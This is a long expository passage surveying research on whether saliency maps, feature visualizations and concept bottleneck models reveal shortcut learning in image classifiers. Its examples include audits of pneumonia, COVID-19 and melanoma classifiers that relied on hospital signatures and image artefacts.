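In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell the birds from the dogs. The network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They computed heatmaps for this network with 15 methods. Many of these use the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. They scored each heatmap by its structural similarity to an ideal one that covers the whole background and nothing else. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

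Against a second ideal map, every method scored at least 0.78, and one method's score rose from 0.075 to 0.98. This map consisted partly of the method's own heatmap of the background without the animal, so a method scores higher if its heatmaps with and without the animal are similar, whether or not they are correct.

Heatmaps did worse on other faults. When a tenth of the training labels were wrong, the heatmap of a mislabelled picture looked much the same whether the network had been trained with the wrong label or the correct one (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Some methods that alter the backward pass and add up only positive contributions, including some versions of relevance propagation, also gave the same heatmaps whatever the weights in the network's later layers. An audit that uses one of these methods may produce a convincing heatmap that has little to do with how the network chooses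 between classes.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the photograph, but some recommended it anyway.

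### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

Marking a heatmap against the background requires knowing that the background is the shortcut, which a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore tested what happens without that knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To measure reliance, they added the signal to pictures without it:

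$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer with signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without signal} \neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training. A network counted as reliant if its score exceeded 0.85, and as sound if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table gives structural similarity scores for the tag in hand X-rays, where the classifier's task was to judge the patient's stage of bone growth. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, Integrated Gradients sums the gradient along a path from a blank image to the picture, and Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals as they pass back through the network.

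| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's heatmap with the tag's position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's heatmap with the tag's position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant with sound network, on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps mark the tag nearly as strongly in the sound network as in the reliant one. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound network (0.76) than in the reliant one (0.71). A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

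The last row represents a developer who has only X-rays without tags. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing in the heatmaps would alert the developer. The high similarity for Guided Backpropagation supports this, but the other three values are low, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. That difference may not help the developer, who has no sound network for comparison and would not know that a tag caused it. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to measure how much explanations reveal about reliance on an unknown signal. It reports that explanations often contain a good deal of information, but in a form that people often cannot see.

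TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it did not report them in sound networks. It was less reliable at detecting the blur, even when the researchers supplied that as a concept. When they left out the planted signal, a statistical test found no difference between the rankings of the remaining concepts in reliant and sound networks. The third approach ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. Tagged pictures became more common near the top of the ranking when the network relied on the tag, but only if the user had chosen to explain the prediction for a tagged picture.

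In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same kind of five-point scale. Only some of them were told that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
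| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant classifier. Explanations lowered the others' median rating of it from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a release.

### Planted artefacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, varied the strength of the shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanting edge to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive X-rays. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion. The classifiers performed better on these images as the proportion rose, and almost perfectly at 100%, so an ordinary test would have favoured the classifier trained on the most contaminated data.

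Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, takes the tenth of the pixels that an explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{artefact pixels in the top 10\%}}{\text{all artefact pixels}}$$

They computed it only on X-rays where adding or removing the artefact changed the answer, which guarantees that the artefact mattered. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. Large artefacts lower the maximum score, so even a perfect heatmap scores at most 0.4 when the artefact covers a quarter of the picture. A second measure tests whether the explanation changes when a change in the artefact changes the answer.

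SHAP and Attri-Net performed best of the six methods. SHAP, which hides blocks of the picture in many combinations to estimate each block's contribution, was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a tag fits inside a block and a long line does not. Attri-Net is itself a classifier that draws a map for each disease and computes its answer from that map with a simple weighted sum. It gave the most balanced results, although they concern a different classifier from the ResNet-50 that the other five methods explained. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the artefact.

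Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an ordinary network and call both leading methods suitable for finding reliance on spurious signals. However, their scores use the artefact's exact outline, so they measure whether the right pixels rank highly, not whether a person would notice the artefact. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), gives an example that a reader could spot without any warning. After the model was trained on X-rays of enlarged hearts tagged with the text "CXR-ROOM1", its summary picture for that disease clearly showed the text. The text also appeared faintly in the summary for oedema, which had no tag of its own but often accompanies an enlarged heart. Retraining with guidance removed it.

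### Pictures made to activate a unit

Several of the searches described earlier rely on feature visualizations, images that a program alters step by step until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such images show how a network processes photographs. They used the final layer of Inception-V1, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because we know what each unit in that layer should respond to. The "cat" unit, for example, should respond to cats. If the image made for this unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

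For each layer, they measured the similarity $s$ between two lists of activations by rank correlation, and rescaled it:

$$\frac{s(\text{visualization, photo of the class}) - s(\text{photos of different classes})}{s(\text{photos of the same class}) - s(\text{photos of different classes})}$$

A value of 1 means the visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than an airplane photograph does. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

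Some mismatch in the earliest layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But the values are also low in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where paws and ears should matter. The test covers one network and one image-generation method, so other combinations may do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that these images cannot guarantee much. Treat a unit as a function $f$ from pictures to activations. A perfect visualization gives the pictures with the highest and lowest activation, along with the two values. Without looking at any picture, one can always guess halfway between the two values and be wrong by at most

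$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Under the theorem, no way of predicting a unit's activation from its visualization guarantees a smaller error than this. For every unit, there is another with exactly the same visualization, and the reader will misjudge the second unit's activation on some picture by at least this amount. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to fit data, and for much simpler functions that only increase. A related result shows that the reader cannot even reliably guess whether a picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

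For example, let $h$ be the strength of horns in a picture and $g$ the strength of grass, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes $0.9h + 0.1g$, and another computes $0.1h + 0.9g$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when $h = g = 1$ and their minimum of 0 when $h = g = 0$, so their visualizations are identical. But for horns without grass, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A viewer cannot tell from an image of a horned animal on grass which of the two features the unit mainly responds to. Of the kinds of function considered, only constant functions and straight lines in a single variable let a viewer predict a unit's activation exactly from its visualizations.

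The theorem concerns the worst case, and researchers rarely use these images alone. It does not rule out the procedure of Neuhaus and colleagues, who used altered images to find candidates and real photographs to confirm them. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualizations to explore and other evidence to confirm. They also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on visualizations to check a network that somebody else supplied.

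### Classifiers that must decide through concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for expected features, one can build the features in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. They compared three ways to train $g$, which predicts concepts from the image, and $f$, which predicts the label from those concepts. Independent training trains $f$ on the true concept values. Sequential training trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on its predictions. Joint training trains both at once, with a weight that balances concept accuracy against label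 accuracy.

The promised guarantee is that the picture can affect the label only through the named concepts. An auditor could then see the reasons for a label, and a doctor could correct a concept and see the diagnosis change. On knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, correcting two of them reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

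Koh and colleagues also tested resistance to a planted shortcut. They gave each of 200 bird species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, and a jointly trained bottleneck got 48.2% wrong, compared with 17.5% and 19.9% on the original photographs. The bottleneck probably helped because many species share a concept, so "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds during training. The researchers warn that an arbitrary list of concepts may not help.

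Results on Waterbirds are no better. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 65.1% for the best earlier bottleneck model in its comparison, and 72.0% for its own model, which ties each concept to regions of the picture. Kirichenko and Izmailov had reached 92.9% by retraining the last layer of an ordinary network.

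### Hidden information in a concept's value

The guarantee fails if a concept's value also encodes other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model's "horns" unit outputs 0.8 for a horned animal on grass and 0.9 for one under palm trees. Both values mean "horns present", so an auditor would see the same reason in both cases. But the second part of the model can use a threshold of 0.85 and answer "ox" only under palm trees.

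Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck for knee X-rays to one concept at a time. For comparison, they predicted the severity grade from that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error and its range across the ten concepts.

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
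| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with a single concept predicted severity better than the true value of that concept would allow, and almost as well as the model with all ten concepts. Its one unit must have carried information about severity that had little to do with the concept it was named after. Models trained in the other two ways had errors much closer to the error of predicting from the true concept.

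Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for the concepts of a bird classifier. The heatmap for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. As the researchers recognize, this is weaker evidence than the errors because the heatmap methods may not suit such models.

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the label predictor should have done no better than chance, but with sequential training it reached 69% accuracy.

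The information came from the concept units' probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than a digit that looks nothing like one. The two units' probabilities therefore roughly indicate where a picture lies among all the others, which helps to separate odd digits from even ones. Concepts defined at random also leaked information in this way, and using more of them leaked more information.

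The problem is worse when the model has no unit for a relevant concept. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent features were present, but the model had units for only two of them. The true values of those two features alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third feature. A user would have concluded that the two features explained the label almost completely.

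### Remedies for leakage

To repair leakage, one needs to measure it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the concept probabilities $\hat{c}$ add about the label $y$ once the plain yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the digit example, the yes-or-no concepts leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even, so an accuracy of 69% means at least 0.1 bits leaked. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage between concepts, as when the "horns" unit also carries information about fur. Leakage between concepts can help the model correct its own errors, but it makes the concept harder to interpret.

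The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before predicting the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this brought accuracy back down to about 50% on data where the concepts carry no information about the label. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. The same paper recovers some of that uncertainty by running the concept predictor many times with random units switched off and averaging the rounded outputs.

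*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the finer values but adds a component that predicts each one from its own concept. Training can then remove from each value whatever its concept does not account for. Mahinpei and colleagues found that two other repairs were not enough. When they gave the model a spare unit for the missing concept, the unit did not reliably learn it. When they made the concept units uncorrelated, one could still predict each concept from the units meant for others, because uncorrelated numbers can depend on each other.

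Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured much about the pictures, although rounded concepts cannot leak by the definition above. Rounding limits how much information a unit can carry, but it does not make the unit respond to the concept it is named after. A "horns" unit that detects grass can still pass the label predictor a yes or no about grass.

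### Concepts added to a finished network

Labelling every training picture for every concept is expensive, so in many recent models researchers add the bottleneck to a network that is already trained. They freeze the network, learn a projection from its activations to named concepts, and train a new classifier on the projection's output. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the named concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

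The reason resembles the earlier example of two units that mixed palm trees and wheels, from which one could still recover both features. Suppose a network's activations vary along only $m$ directions, so that $a = Uz$ with $m$ numbers in $z$. A random projection $P$ onto at least $m$ values gives $c = PUz$, and one can undo the mixing:

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

Here $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication. The new classifier can in effect rebuild the old activations and make the same predictions, regardless of what the values are named. As with the probes trained on false positives, the meaningless baseline scores so well that a high score is weak evidence that a concept matches its name.

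A better test is to replace the trained classifier with the correct rule, such as "red, striped and square means class 7", which works if the concepts are right. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this on computer-generated shapes in 36 classes, where they knew every concept.

| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
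| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier scores almost perfectly in every row, so its score reveals none of the failures. The last row also shows that concept accuracy can make a model look better than it is. Grounding DINO, a program that locates objects from a description, often failed to detect the shapes' features, but any one shape lacks most of the listed features, so "absent" is usually the right answer. The failure is partly due to the test, because the program was trained on natural photographs, not on shapes against a white background.

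One cause of failure is a difference between the pictures used to learn the concepts and those used for the task. The researchers estimate this difference by training a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the difference is about $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 for indistinguishable sets and 2 for completely distinct ones. This estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors in the concepts, and calculating it requires no concept labels for the task.

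The other cause is systematic labelling errors. Random errors largely cancel out (third row), but an automatic labeller that reports a boat whenever it finds water trains the "boat" unit to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. On average, this correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, whose concepts performed worst under the correct rule. The measure is therefore unreliable unless the size of the errors is also known, and computing it requires the true labels that such models are designed to do without.

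In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) present an audit for cases where no true answers are available. They alter regions of a retinal photograph, record how the scores for concepts such as "blood vessels" change, and fit a simpler model that predicts the change from the altered regions. They rate the explanation on five qualities, including stability and faithfulness. For concepts from MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, the simpler model accounted for 85% of the variation. Concepts from a model that processes images and text did better on faithfulness for "blood vessels" and on stability under some artefacts. A good fit shows that the concept scores respond predictably to the image, but the scores for a leaking concept can also respond predictably.

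### When a clean result counts as evidence

How much a clean result is worth depends on two numbers that only tests with known answers can supply. Let $d$ be the chance that a method, in the hands of its user, detects a shortcut the classifier relies on, and let $f$ be the chance of a false alarm on a sound classifier. A clean result multiplies the odds that the classifier relies on a shortcut by

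$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a clean result lowers even odds of a shortcut to 1 to 9, a chance of 10%. With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.4$, it lowers them only to 5 to 6, a chance of about 45%. If a method detects only shortcuts that the user already suspects, $d$ and $f$ are both close to zero for all other shortcuts, and a clean result barely changes the odds.

A clean result is therefore evidence of trustworthiness only if the method has found planted shortcuts of the kind in question, in a similar network, when its users had not been told what to look for. The method must also have reported no problems in networks known to be sound. If it reads named concepts, they must perform clearly better than random concepts, and applying the correct rule to them must give the right label.

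Even then, $d$ is probably too high, because planted shortcuts tend to be strong. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) counted a network as reliant on a planted signal only if the signal changed more than 85% of its answers, and a natural shortcut may change far fewer. A value of $d$ measured on one kind of shortcut also doesn't carry over to another. A developer who has measured $d$ only on hospital tags can't treat a clean result as evidence that the network doesn't rely on background blur.

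## Audits of medical image classifiers

The planted hospital tags imitate a problem that researchers had already found in real X-rays. Hospitals leave different marks on their images and treat different kinds of patients, so a classifier can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing. The table gives the AUC, which here is the share of pairs in which a patient with pneumonia scores higher than one without it.

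| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both, pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the pooled test but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. This is possible because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 73% of the pairs in the pooled test therefore match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Sorting the X-rays by hospital gets all of these right. Another 25% of the pairs come from a single hospital, where sorting is no better than tossing a coin, and it gets the last 2% wrong. The expected AUC is

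$$0.73 + \frac{0.25}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the X-rays by each hospital's pneumonia rate and ignored the images altogether.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but cropping them out would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

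The problem also arises with data from a single hospital. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common (32.8%, against 41.1% in the inpatient wards). The researchers discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

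These results show that the hospital can be identified from an X-ray, but not that a pneumonia classifier uses this information. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
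|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the first table is weaker evidence. The same network scored slightly higher in Indiana than within either training hospital, so much of the drop comes from the inflated pooled score of 0.931.

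### COVID-19 and the limits of outside data

Many developers trained early COVID-19 detectors on an extreme version of these unbalanced sets, taking all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from elsewhere. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding. The source predicts the label perfectly, so a network can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the disease, without using any information from the lungs.

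DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), researchers at the school, audited such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a network representative of dozens of published ones, varied it slightly and audited hundreds of the resulting models. They used many models because training is partly random, so a single one might have had an unusual fault. The models performed worse on new datasets, and the researchers concluded that the detectors relied on differences in how hospitals had taken the images. The detector built on PubMedCLIP, described earlier, later failed in a similar way.

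DeGrave and colleagues also argue that good results on outside data do not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in new hospitals too. For example, Zech and colleagues point out that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung could instead learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it. Since doctors everywhere use this treatment, the network might do well on stored X-rays from any hospital. In an emergency department, however, it could miss patients who have not yet been treated and still need the diagnosis.

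DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to explain how a model reaches its decisions before anyone uses it on patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a different position, taken by a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. For AI-based biomarkers, the panel made performance and generalizability essential but explanations only recommended. On this view, success in clinical trials can justify using a tool even if nobody can explain its individual predictions.

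The chest tube example supports both sides. A trial on newly arrived emergency patients would probably expose the shortcut without any inspection of the network, but testing on another collection of stored X-rays might not. Inspection is therefore most valuable before such a trial or when none is planned. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, holding that an inspection must separately establish that a feature influences the prediction and that the explanation makes clinical sense. The chest tube would meet only the first requirement.

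### The ABCDE rule as a list of expected features

For melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, dermatologists have condensed the visible warning signs into the ABCDE rule:

- **Asymmetry**: the two halves of the lesion do not match.
- **Border**: the edge is ragged, notched or blurred.
- **Colour**: the lesion has several colours or shades.
- **Diameter**: the lesion is large, commonly more than 6 mm across.
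- **Evolving**: the lesion is changing.

Dreyer and colleagues used the rule to audit a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Its training images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs. The researchers turned each letter of the rule into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and added a list of signs of other skin conditions. A third list contained spurious features reported in earlier studies, including rulers, plasters, hairs, ink marks and reddish skin. They then computed alignment scores and relevance as in the ox audit, but with a CLIP model trained on skin lesions.

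The rule does not translate perfectly into features of a photograph. A single picture cannot show change over time, so the phrases for "evolving" include "bleeding" and "crusty surface", which are at best indirect signs of change. Diameter can be judged only if the magnification is known or the picture includes a ruler. Redness counts as spurious in the phrase "red skin", but "red and blue color" is one of the phrases for melanoma.

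Some units matched clinical signs. Units for a blue-white veil and irregular streaks supported "melanoma", and a unit for regular borders supported "other". But the audit also found units for a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. The plaster and red skin were highly relevant to "other", while the scale was slightly more relevant to "melanoma" than to "other". Both associations in the data have plausible explanations. For example, doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

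A classifier that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless lesion could miss a melanoma beside a plaster. Dreyer and colleagues could not measure how often this happens on the original test set, because it contained no melanomas with plasters or reddened skin. They created such images by pasting in plasters and rulers from other test images or by tinting whole images red.

### Pruning and retraining

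They tried two repairs. First, they pruned 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because their labels matched artefacts. Second, they used the same units to find training images with artefacts, removed those images, and retrained the network while pasting artefacts onto other training images at random.

Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% on melanomas. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts added to the test images. The pruned network still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on lesions other than melanoma when the images were tinted red.

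Pruning probably failed because the remaining 472 units still carried information about the artefacts, as in the earlier example of a cue shared by four units. Retraining changes how the whole network responds, because the pasted artefacts no longer predict the label. But the test also used pasted artefacts, so it may overstate how well the retrained network handles real ones.

The result for red tint is puzzling because, if the network treats red skin as evidence for "other", tinting a harmless lesion should help the network classify it correctly. A possible explanation is that the tint colours the lesion as well as the skin around it, and an unusual colour in the lesion can be a sign of melanoma. If so, the test did not isolate the feature the audit had found. The researchers tested both repairs only on images from ISIC 2019, so it is unknown whether the retrained network would do better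 at a new clinic.

### A red tint that hides melanomas

In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a different kind of classifier. Using ISIC 2019 again, they trained a linear classifier on image vectors from the skin-lesion CLIP model and examined it with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the most relevant directions for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. The researchers then made the test images redder.

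| | Original images | Redder images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas classified correctly | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions classified correctly | 68.1% | 82.8% |

This time, the change went in the direction the audit predicted. The change also shows that a single accuracy figure can hide a dangerous fault. If one lesion in ten were a melanoma, the tint would raise overall accuracy from 69% to 81% but double the number of melanomas the classifier missed.

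To correct this, they estimated the direction $\mathbf{d}$ along which image vectors move when a picture becomes redder. They then retrained the linear classifier after adding a random amount $\alpha$ of this direction to each training vector $\mathbf{x}$. The effect is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. If $\alpha$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the label $y$, the expected loss for a classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ is

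$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}))^2\big] = (y - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 + \sigma^2(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})^2$$

The last term penalizes any weight on redness, so training reduces that weight unless redness is useful enough to offset the penalty. After the correction, reddening the images lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

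One of the two directions now counted slightly in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this would be valid if the direction responded to redness in the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red or pink. Tinting the whole image cannot show whether the direction responds to redness in the lesion or elsewhere. This test, too, used only images from ISIC 2019.

### From a few examples to a direction

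Both audits began with a list of suspected artefacts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a procedure that can start without one, and tested it on skin lesions, chest X-rays and images of the digestive tract. Some of the artefacts were real, such as rulers, plasters and pacemakers. They planted others, including a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, which they added to 20% of the melanomas. The procedure has four steps:

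1. Group images or units by how the network uses them, and have a person inspect the unusual groups.
2. Use the images that show an artefact to find its direction in a layer.
3. Rank the other images by their activation along this direction, check the highest-ranked ones, add any new examples and compute the direction again.
4. Correct the network and test it on images with the artefact inserted.

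The first step extends spectral relevance analysis, which works best for cues in a fixed position. When Pahde and colleagues grouped heatmaps of melanoma images, they found the black circle, but the images with rulers did not form a group. Grouping by the relevance of internal units revealed both cues. However, if a cue is present in half of a class, relying on it is normal behaviour for the network and does not stand out as unusual. A person therefore has to inspect the typical groups as well.

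For the second and third steps, Pahde and colleagues compared directions with single units. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it.

| Artefact | Network and layer | Direction | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ruler | VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 0.88 | 0.56 |
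| Pacemaker | VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Pacemaker | ResNet-50, last block | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The first two rows fit the explanation for why pruning failed in the SemanticLens audit. In another VGG-16 trained on the same collection, no single unit detected plasters or rulers nearly as well as a combination of units did. The pacemaker in the ResNet is an exception. The search also found images with rulers and pacemakers that the artefact labels had missed.

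The best direction for finding an artefact is not necessarily the best one for removing it. Suppose a ruler adds $t$ to one unit, and hair adds $n$ to that unit and to a second one:

$$a_1 = t + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

A classifier can detect the ruler perfectly from $a_1 - a_2$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But adding a ruler to an image changes only $a_1$, so the ruler's own direction is $(1, 0)$. Removing activation along $(1, -1)$ would also alter the second unit, which has nothing to do with rulers. For corrections, Pahde and colleagues therefore use the covariance between the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and the artefact label $t$, divided by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the average activations with and without the artefact:

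$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\mathbf{a}, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{without}}$$

In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$ as long as hair is equally common with and without rulers.

### When the direction is gone but the shortcut remains

Pahde and colleagues report how well the corrections worked for the planted artefacts, but they give no such results for the real ones. The table gives accuracy on skin lesions after they inserted the black circle into test images of every class.

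| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| Penalize sensitivity to the circle's pixels | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| Penalize sensitivity to the circle's direction | 64% | 76% | 31% |
| Remove the direction from every image | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| Remove it only from selected images | 59% | 60% | 30% |

On images without the circle, the uncorrected networks scored 81 to 87%. Removing the direction from every image lowered the VGG-16's score to 42%, presumably because the direction also carried information about the lesion. The other corrections lowered scores by at most five points.

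The vision transformer's results show that an auditor who relies on internal measurements can miss a shortcut. Penalizing the circle's direction reduced the network's measured sensitivity to it from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The transformer had stopped using the measured direction but evidently still responded to the circle in some other way.

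All these tests used held-out images from the same collections as the training data. Like the two melanoma audits, they show how a network responds to known artefacts but not how it performs in a new hospital.

### Describing medical images with text

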